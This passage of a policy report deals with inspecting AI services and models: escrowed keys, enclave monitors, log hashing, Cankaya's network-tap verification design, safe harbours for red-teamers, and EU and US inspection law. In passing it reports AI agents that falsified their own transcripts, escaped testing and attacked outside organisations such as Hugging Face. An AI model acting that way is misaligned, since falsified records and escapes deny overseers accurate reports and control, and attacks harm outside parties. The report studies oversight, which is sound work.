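- **Old messages become vulnerable.** Modern systems delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. An escrow agent needs a long-lasting key that opens them all. In some systems, whoever holds the key can also forge messages.
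- **More code means more flaws.** Thousands of developers would have to build the access correctly, and its secrecy would make it harder to test.
- **The keys attract thieves.** Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them between several people, but police want access too quickly for that.
- **Other countries will want the same.** A company that builds access for London will find it hard to refuse Beijing.

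There is evidence that this kind of access gets abused. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping function in a Vodafone telephone switch to listen in on 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one. These cases show that the risk is real, but they don't show how often such systems fail or how many crimes they help to solve.

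The authorities reply that society already accepts searches under a warrant. A judge can let the police into a suspect's home or open her post, and the British government sees no reason to treat the online world differently. James Comey, then head of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that it would be safer to design access in from the start than to add it later. This is a strong argument for legal authority, but most of the specialists' objections concern whether access can be limited to the people who have that authority, since a law that says who may use a key can't stop someone else from stealing it.

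Officials have also proposed schemes without a master key. In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's encrypted chat. They argued that criminals would not simply change services when they learned of such access. The scheme would not create a store of keys for thieves to target, but the app would have to mislead users about who was in the conversation.

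Another proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks material before encrypting it and reports only matches. In 2021, Apple announced a version that would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with known abuse images, but it later dropped the plan. Levy and Robinson argued in 2022 that such scanning could be done safely in many situations.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Bugs in our Pockets*. They call such scanning bulk interception because it searches everyone without suspicion. They warn that governments could add new targets to a list that users could not check. Criminals could alter images to avoid a match, attackers could exploit the scanner on a phone, and false matches could expose innocent people. In their letter of December 2026, the scientists say that nobody can yet build a detector of new abuse images or grooming with an error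 rate below a few percent.

### Do the objections apply to AI oversight?

Both papers are about police access to people's communications. AI oversight can require much less access, so their objections apply to only some designs.

| Objection | A key that opens any conversation | A monitor that emits only an alert category | An inspection of the model with no user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief could read many people's chats | Holds | Weakens | Fails |
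| Extra code creates flaws | Weakens | Weakens | Mostly fails |
| Other governments will demand the same | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| It searches people without suspicion | Weakens | Holds | Fails |
| Its purpose can expand | Holds | Weakens if outsiders can check the rules | Weakens |
| False alarms harm innocent people | Mostly fails | Holds | Fails |
| Criminals can avoid it | Holds | Weakens | Does not apply |

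If an enclave service kept encrypted chats and gave an overseer a key to all of them, that would be key escrow, and the case against it is nearly as strong as it was in 2015. The chats might be more revealing than messages, because people ask an AI about their health, work and relationships in one place. A service that now deletes its chats would also have to start keeping them.

Two of the objections in *Keys Under Doormats* are weaker for AI services. Only a few large services would need to build the access, rather than the huge number of developers the paper considered. And someone investigating last month's incident can usually wait a few days, so the service could split the key among a judge, the operator and an independent auditor, and a thief would need all three parts. But once the key existed, police would ask for faster access, and each exception would make the key easier to steal.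 Most oversight doesn't need such a key, since a user can volunteer her chat and an inspector can test the model with invented ones.

A monitor inside the enclave can read chats and send the operator only an alert category, such as "cyberattack". Nobody outside the enclave holds a key, so there is much less to steal, although a monitor that compares conversations over time needs a stored history. Some of the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* don't apply because the monitor runs on the company's servers. It adds no scanner to the user's phone and can't search her photos. If the operator keeps part of the monitor secret, criminals also can't practise evading it on a copy at home.

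The objection to searching everyone still holds, because the monitor reads every chat. Even a short alert may give a repressive state all it needs if it includes a name and a label such as "criticises the government". An independent auditor who could read the monitor's rules would notice such a category, but a law could still force the operator to add it openly.

False alarms are also a serious problem. At an error rate of 2%, the hypothetical service with 10 million chats a day would produce about 200,000 false alerts daily, 20 times as many as in the earlier example. The scientists' estimate of a few percent is for detecting abuse images and grooming, so a monitor for AI chats might do better or worse. Nearly all of the researchers' criticism of phone scanning applies to a monitor that reports users to the authorities, but one that only makes the model refuse to answer gives the police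 no list of names to demand.

An inspector can examine a model without any user data by running invented prompts through a copy of it and perhaps studying its internal computations. This doesn't involve reading anyone's messages or weakening encryption, so it is a mistake to cite *Keys Under Doormats* against it. If the copy ran on a separate machine, flaws in the inspector's tools would not affect customers. Other governments might still ask for the same inspection, but they would be asking for the developer's secrets, which the developer can protect with a secure enclave and a contract.

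Two privacy risks remain. A model trained on users' chats may have memorised some of them, and the privacy policy in Heppner's case allowed such training. The inspector should therefore treat any personal details in the answers as real until she knows otherwise. A tool that reads a model's internal computations could also later be connected to live traffic, so the terms of the inspection should require a new decision before this happens.

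An inspection that uses no real conversations can show what a model is capable of but not who has misused it. If the inspector needs real conversations, any readable copy she makes is another record that a court can order someone to hand over. She should copy as little as possible and agree in advance when to delete the copies.

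## Responding to a refusal without legal force

Suppose two customers tell a consumer group that their bank's AI assistant showed them a stranger's balance. The group asks the bank for last month's tool-use logs, which record every account the assistant looked up. The bank refuses, and the group has no legal power to compel it. A developer can face the same problem when it asks a business customer about suspicious traffic.

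After a refusal, an inspector can still ask for reasons, narrow the request, offer a protected setting, accept substitute evidence, limit the service, publish the refusal, or take the matter to a board or a government. It usually makes sense to try the gentler options first, but if people are in immediate danger, the inspector should go straight to whoever can stop the harm.

### Keeping the request alive

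The group should first ask the bank to preserve the logs, which may otherwise be gone before the two sides agree. It should then ask for the bank's reasons, because they show what might change its mind. If the bank is worried about customers' account details, the group can offer to do without them. If the bank cites a contract with its cloud host, the group can ask to see the clause. The bank may give a false reason or keep changing its reasons, so the group should set a date after which it will treat the refusal as final.

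The group might instead ask only how many times the assistant looked up an account that did not belong to the logged-in customer. The answer would not reveal anyone's balance, but it could be too high or too low. It might include innocent lookups for couples with joint accounts, and it would miss a leak in which the assistant repeated text from someone else's conversation without looking anything up. The group should therefore write the question itself and say in advance which answers would lead it to ask for more.

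The bank may agree to show the logs in a supervised room, or to run the group's code on them in an enclave. If it still refuses, fear of a leak was probably not its only reason. Such protections can also put the inspector at a disadvantage. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a model's owner may want to watch evaluators work, to be sure they stay within agreed limits and handle secrets safely. Anyone who watches closely will learn what the evaluators suspect. A neutral observer who reports only breaches of the rules would solve this problem for both sides.

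### Accepting substitute evidence

A substitute is useful only if it would be hard to produce with a faulty system. Suppose the group thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a serious leak, and the bank offers its own summary, in which it reports no problems. The bank would send such a summary 95% of the time if the assistant were sound, and might send it 80% of the time if the assistant were leaky, since the bank may not know about the leak. The summary should therefore lower the group's estimate only to 8.6%. If the group instead ran its own test, which sound assistants pass 95% of the time and leaky ones 20%, a pass would lower the estimate to 2.3%. These numbers are invented, but the bank's summary would be weak evidence under any similar assumptions.

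| What the party refuses to show | Possible substitute | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use logs | A count from a query that the inspector wrote | How often one kind of fault occurred | Other faults, and entries that someone edited |
| Real conversations | Tests with volunteers' accounts | That a fault exists | Rare faults and deliberate misuse |
| Weights | A test of the model in an enclave | How that copy behaves | Whether customers get the same model |
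| Internal reports | A signed answer from a named executive | Who is responsible if the answer is false | Anything the executive does not know |
| Access to the machines | The cloud company's records | How much computing took place, and when | What the computing was for |

Two weak substitutes can be fairly strong together if they come from different people. If volunteers were reading each other's balances, the bank would have to be unlucky or dishonest to count zero suspicious look-ups. The two sides should agree beforehand what result would settle the question, because otherwise the bank can call any result reassuring and the group can call any result inadequate. The group's report should also say what it asked for and what it got instead.

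Cloud-company records come from someone other than the party under inspection. To bill a customer, a host needs to know how many chips the customer used, and it usually also records how much data went in and out and who started each machine. If a developer says it shut a model down on July 13 but its bill shows thousands of busy chips on July 20, it needs to explain what those chips were running. It may have been a different model, and the bill doesn't show which model ran. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that totals like these, such as the share of computing used for training, reveal too little to catch secret work.

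The host also owes its customer confidentiality, so an inspector without legal powers will normally need the customer's permission. That permission is easiest to get in the original contract, before anyone has a reason to refuse. A developer that won't open its logs may still let the host confirm one figure. The host isn't always independent of the developer. Google, for example, would be vouching for itself if it supplied records about Gemini.

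### Testing without permission

The consumer group can also test the assistant without the bank's help, by asking volunteers who bank there to try to get each other's balances. If one of them succeeds, the leak exists whatever the bank says. Failure by all of them is weaker evidence, because an assistant that leaks in one conversation in 1,000 would show no leak in 100 attempts about 90% of the time.

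The volunteers might be breaking the system's terms of service. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that such terms often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of them deters honest testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised images. Uncertainty about such penalties gives researchers a reason to study less important risks.

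Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its model in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and give up claims under section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend testers' accounts and would let testers appeal any suspension. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's data.

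One objection is that attackers will call themselves researchers. The proposal handles this well for lawsuits, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did. Someone who sold a method for getting round the safeguards would not qualify. Suspensions are harder, since a developer has to act on suspicious traffic before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers, give them access keys that the developer can trace, and answer for any misuse. That would help, but a developer that worked only with friendly universities would again be choosing its own inspectors. Under the proposal, the developer also should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test.

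Most of the progress since then has come through voluntary promises. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). OpenAI widened its existing policy to cover some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour that other organisations can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). US law has changed less. The US Copyright Office acknowledged the gap in protection but granted no exemption, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers can bind themselves by contract without waiting for a law.

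The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models has some of the most detailed terms. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This does not apply to a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. Signatories may not sue or suspend evaluators who follow the developer's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The disclosure procedure cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code does not clearly protect applicants the developer rejects.

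A developer's safe harbour does not bind the bank, so the consumer group's volunteers would also need a promise from the bank, and perhaps one from the host. They have more to lose than a researcher with a chatbot account, because the bank could close the accounts their salaries are paid into.

### Recording fingerprints now and opening records later

Records are weaker evidence if their owner could have edited them after the dispute began. The bank could easily remove that doubt by computing a hash of the day's logs each night and sending it to an outside auditor. Before hashing each file, it would add a long random number so that nobody could guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. The auditor would learn nothing about customers from the hash. If a dispute arose in March about a day in January, the bank would open that day's file and the auditor would check that it still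 matched the hash.

The bank could still refuse to open the file, but it would then be breaking a specific promise about a specific day, which outsiders can judge much more easily than a general reluctance to share logs.

A nightly hash does not help if the logs were false to begin with. The agents at OpenAI that falsified their own transcripts could have done so before anyone took a fingerprint. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with this by recording traffic as it crosses the cable. The design is a working draft for an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, that want to check each other's data centres. One state's data centre (the operator) has to satisfy the other state (the verifier):

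1. A simple device called a network tap sits on the cable into a group of AI servers. It hashes everything that passes, without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same ones. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
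4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, at random or because of a dispute, and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the operator's building.
5. The operator brings the matching records into that room, with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
6. At least three separate computers check the records against the hashes. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each reruns the model and looks for breaches of the agreed rules, such as the use of an unapproved model.
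7. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only which hashes passed. If something is, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

Random checks are good at finding repeated violations. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, n checks have a 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> chance of catching at least one violation. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching violations that affect one piece of work in 1,000, however large the data centre is. But random checks are very unlikely to find a single event. In a fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day, an example that Cankaya uses, 3,000 checks would have about a one in 5.7 million chance of including one particular request. Opening records in a dispute works better for a single event, because the inspector already knows roughly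 when it happened.

**False alarms** could wreck the arrangement. If one check in 1,000 failed for an innocent reason, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms daily, and the verifier could not tell them from real violations at the same rate. If one check in a million failed innocently, there would be about one false alarm a year. The design therefore includes several safeguards:

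- The operator logs the type of chip, the software, the exact weights, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. These details affect rounding, so without them an honest rerun might give a slightly different answer.
- The parties treat different failures differently. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the operator has failed the check. If the record matches but the rerun gives another answer, the cause may be a false statement or a technical fault, and the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree, and no result leaves the room.
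- They test the system before relying on it, to learn what ordinary faults look like.
- They limit the number of faults they will tolerate, because a dishonest verifier could leak one bit of secret information each time it caused a fault on purpose.
- They agree in advance on an investigation that reveals a little more at each stage and ends by blaming either error or cheating.

The last safeguard matters most and is the least developed. Cankaya leaves the investigation out of the design but cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. The parties might first repeat the calculation on other machines, then open the neighbouring records, and only then let a joint team question the operator's engineers.

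Rival states need this equipment because neither can rely on an enclave whose chips the other's companies may have tampered with. In this design, each side uses computers it trusts, and the only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without software, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope. They would also need guards or cameras around the equipment. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but some components still need to be built. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, might one day replace the isolated room, but one system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

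A bank and an auditor in the same country can probably make do with the nightly hash. In either version, someone has to keep the original records. A service that deletes every chat cannot open one later, so the parties need to agree on a retention period. A record deleted on schedule should not count as a refusal.

### Limiting the service, publishing the refusal and escalating

A developer can restrict a customer that will not answer its questions, as Anthropic did when it limited businesses that refused data retention to older models. The restriction reduces the harm the customer could do but provides no evidence of what the customer has already done. It also affects honest customers that must protect their clients' confidentiality, while a determined misuser can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A developer can make the restriction less damaging by turning off only the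 risky function, such as the model's ability to run code. The consumer group has no service to withdraw, but it can advise people not to use the assistant.

Publishing a refusal shows that someone asked a reasonable question and got no answer, but it does not prove guilt, because many honest parties refuse. The group should give the bank a chance to reply, then publish the exact request, the bank's reasons and the question that remains open. Sending the same request to ten banks would help, since one refusal is more informative if the other nine agreed. Publication may end any cooperation, and it alerts a guilty party, which could then destroy evidence. The group should also avoid seeming to blackmail the bank. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, an evaluator who uses findings to threaten a developer loses protection, but disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in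 advance does not count as a threat.

An evaluator can take a refusal to the developer's board if its contract allows. Others may have to approach a government, though sometimes the government is the reason for the refusal. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to US government tests. An official who is already testing a model could put the inspector's question to its developer. These agreements are also voluntary, so the developer could refuse again. Some regulators, however, can fine a company or search its offices. An inspector who escalates also loses control of the evidence.

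### When a government causes the refusal

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, with the developers' agreement. On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), notes that Politico had a second source, and a British official confirmed the story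 to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. It said only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic may have had less choice than "declined" suggests, since a Commerce Department directive in June had led it to withdraw two models already on sale.

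OpenAI limited a release at the Trump administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff the company had informed the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". A White House official later called companies' participation "voluntary", but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers would need government approval for their lists of early users. A developer that needs this approval has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

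The American reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws might find them in government systems, and each additional tester is another place the model could leak from. That justifies a short delay, but hardly an open-ended one for an experienced testing body run by a close ally. If the model goes on sale in the meantime, the institute loses its chance to find problems before the public does.

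The delay may have been short. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An inspector in the institute's position would gain little by asking the developer for less, because the obstacle is the government. It could ask the developer to state in writing that it would agree if the government did, and then take the matter up with the government. It could also ask the American testers to share their results or to run the British questions for it, but it would then depend on their work. If the inspector publishes the refusal, it should name whoever caused it, but a developer under a secrecy order may be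 unable to say who that was. Some technology companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop when it is no longer true. AI developers could do the same for requests to withhold a model, although a government might forbid that too.

### Emergency access with several key-holders

Sometimes an inspector cannot wait for an answer. Suppose a monitor detects an ongoing attack from the bank's account at night, and nobody at the bank picks up the phone. The developer can suspend the account, but it may need to read the conversations to warn the victims, and only the bank has the key. The bank could prepare for this by consenting in advance to emergency access and dividing the key among several holders.

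The five holders might be the bank, the developer, the cloud company, an independent auditor and a retired judge. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two holders learn nothing about it.

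Suppose each holder is reachable 95% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised, for example through a bribe or a stolen password. The table shows what happens when these failures are independent and when some share a cause. All the inputs are invented.

| Holders who must agree | Enough are reachable, independent | Enough are compromised, independent | Enough are reachable, shared causes | Enough are compromised, shared causes |
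|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 0.4% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.008% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.00008% | 97.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.0000003% | 84% | 1.0% |

If failures are independent, three of five is a good choice. Requiring all five would fail almost a quarter of the time and would give each holder a veto. With three of five, the bank should understand before it signs that the other four holders can override its refusal, since they could supply three shares 98.6% of the time.

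In the last two columns, each holder's overall figures are still 95% and 2%, but there is a 2% chance that one event, such as a network failure, puts all five out of reach, and a 1% chance that another, such as a flaw in shared software, compromises all five. The chance that three holders are compromised then rises from 0.008% to 1%, about 130 times as high. Requiring four or five holders barely helps, because the same event compromises everyone. Choosing holders who work for different organisations, use different software and live in different countries helps more, since a single government could otherwise put pressure on all of them.

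Even a divided key is a form of key escrow, with the dangers that security researchers have described since the 1990s. The bank can limit the damage by using a new key for each day's conversations, so that one emergency never opens a year of records. Holders should also practise, because nobody knows whether they are reachable 95% of the time until someone calls them at night. The agreement should set these rules:

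1. The person asking for access states in writing what the danger is, which records are needed and why the request can't wait.
2. Each holder decides separately. The shares come together only inside an enclave, which releases the named records to one investigator, logs what it released and deletes the key.
3. The bank receives notice immediately, and the people whose conversations the investigator read receive it within 30 days. Only someone who holds no share can extend that period, and only to a fixed date.
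4. A reviewer who holds no share examines every use within a month and publishes the number of uses and how many were justified. After an unjustified one, the investigator deletes the copies and the holders who approved it lose their shares.

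## Compelling inspection by law

A regulator with a legal power to inspect doesn't need the bank's or the developer's agreement, but it must meet the conditions set by the law. These may include stating a reason, getting a warrant, or showing that less intrusive methods have failed. As of late 2026, the EU has broad powers of this kind over AI models. American states mostly require developers to publish documents, and federal officials rely on laws written for other purposes.

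### From a letter to a fine in the EU

The EU AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office does this work and has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

An investigation usually starts with a letter from the European Commission. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The letter must give its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

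Evaluating the model itself requires stronger grounds. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation for systemic risk by issuing an alert, which a simple majority of the panel must approve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but it doesn't need approval from the board or a judge. The Commission can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can have its own staff do the evaluation or appoint independent experts.

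If something is wrong, *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedies for a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The law uses the word "request" at every stage, but refusing can lead to a large fine. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include withholding information, misleading the Commission, refusing access to the model and ignoring a corrective measure. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for refusing access even if its model is safe. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the EU's Court of Justice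 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

None of these articles lets officials enter premises by force or seize servers. If a developer would rather pay a fine than give access, the Commission's remaining option is to take the model off the EU market. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which under other EU laws accumulate until the company complies, but it sets no rate for them.

The bank can start this process through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is open to businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model and think the model's developer has broken the rules, but not to the bank's customers.

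### How deep the EU's inspectors can go

The Act is vague about how deep an evaluation can go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to examine and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. Unlike METR, which had to negotiate its access at Anthropic and OpenAI, the Commission can demand access, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation and a formal decision states the means and the deadline.

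The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors do. This keeps the test questions secret but removes the developer's best way of noticing that an inspector has copied the weights. An independent party could keep the log instead, though the regulation doesn't provide for this.

The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few people can do this work and many of them have worked with the companies. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

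In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Otherwise the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

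Neither the Act's article on evaluations nor the regulation gives deployers or end users a say. An inspector with access to the host's machines might be able to see the conversations of the bank's customers as the model processes them. EU data-protection law also binds the Commission, so it would need a good reason to look at these conversations. Inspectors can answer most questions about a model's capabilities with invented prompts instead.

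The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. A developer whose service runs in an enclave that nobody can open could probably comply by giving inspectors another copy of the model. The inspectors would then learn about the model but not about how the live service behaves.

### High-risk systems

National authorities supervise AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness. The bank's chat assistant is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the bank also used it to assess loan applications. For a bank's system, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

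Under Article 74, the company that provides a high-risk system must give the authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, as far as the authority needs them. The authority can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that it has exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. The Commission does not have to show this when it investigates a systemic risk in a general-purpose model. These powers will matter little for now, because in 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

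### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Until then, the office had relied on informal talks about compliance. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers such talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

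After their agents attacked outside organisations during tests in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg has since reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening proceedings is a step towards a fine, but the Commission can demand more information or access to a model without it.

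Staffing may limit the Commission's inspections more than its legal powers do. In July, The Next Web counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for enforcement. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received the August requests, so the unit has roughly one person for each. At OpenAI, three evaluators needed several visits and extensive help from AI to study a single incident. The Commission will probably need outside experts for any inspection of similar depth.

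### Whether testing is exempt

Both incidents happened during testing, which may be the companies' best defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service, and Article 2(6) exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to the tests. Huxiu's article describes this as a structural gap, because a dangerous model may cause harm before anyone tries to sell it.

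Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the case for a wider reading. The exemption for science covers only systems that developers build and use solely for that purpose, and the Act treats research aimed at products differently. To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained in a laboratory to study deception would be exempt, but work on making a commercial model more capable would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale.

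Pistillo also points out that the Act covers AI systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". A developer could therefore fall under the Act when its staff start using a system, even if customers never see it. This argument is weaker for a system that only American staff use. Even under this argument, Article 2(8) exempts testing before internal use.

The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such tests as temporary trials with human participants and official approval. An accidental escape hardly fits that description, even when the agent reaches the real world by breaking into another company's computers.

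The Commission's better argument probably starts with the models the companies sell. As Pistillo notes, a developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model covered by the Act throughout its life, including before its release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol powered a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If that model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not say that every agent involved was an unreleased prototype. No court has ruled on these points. A developer that never released the model it was testing would have the strongest claim to the exemption.

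### A refused inspection in the United States

The Commission can order an evaluation without a judge's approval, but American inspectors often need that approval because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. If Congress passed a law that let federal inspectors examine AI models at a developer's office, and the developer turned them away, the inspectors might need a judge's approval to enter.

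The Supreme Court dealt with a similar refusal in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A tenant in San Francisco had repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The court held that he was entitled to refuse because the inspectors should have obtained a warrant. But it made the warrant easier to get than one in a criminal case. The inspectors needed reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect, such as the time since the last visit or the condition of the area, but did not need evidence that his flat broke the rules. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the court extended the protection to a locked warehouse.

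In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a workplace-safety inspector. Federal law allowed such inspections without a warrant in almost every industry. The court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, but could get one by showing that a neutral plan had selected the business. It expected most owners to keep consenting, and noted that inspectors could still arrive unannounced because they could get a warrant without telling the owner.

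Under these rules, an AI developer's refusal would delay an inspection but not prevent it. To justify a warrant, the inspectors could tell a judge that they examine every large developer once a year, or every developer that reports a serious incident. They would have more trouble if they had picked one company without an explanation, since the warrant requirement exists to prevent that.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) governs requests for records. The city required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. An official can instead issue a subpoena, and a business that objects can ask a judge to cancel it. If the police fear that someone will alter the register, they can guard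 it until the hearing.

An inspector who wants an AI company's logs is in much the same position as the police who wanted the hotel register. A sound inspection law would give the company a few days to object and require it to preserve the logs in the meantime. The law should also keep demands narrow. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A standing demand for all of a chatbot's logs could be challenged on the same ground, and conversations reveal far more than rental listings do.

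### Could AI become a closely regulated industry?

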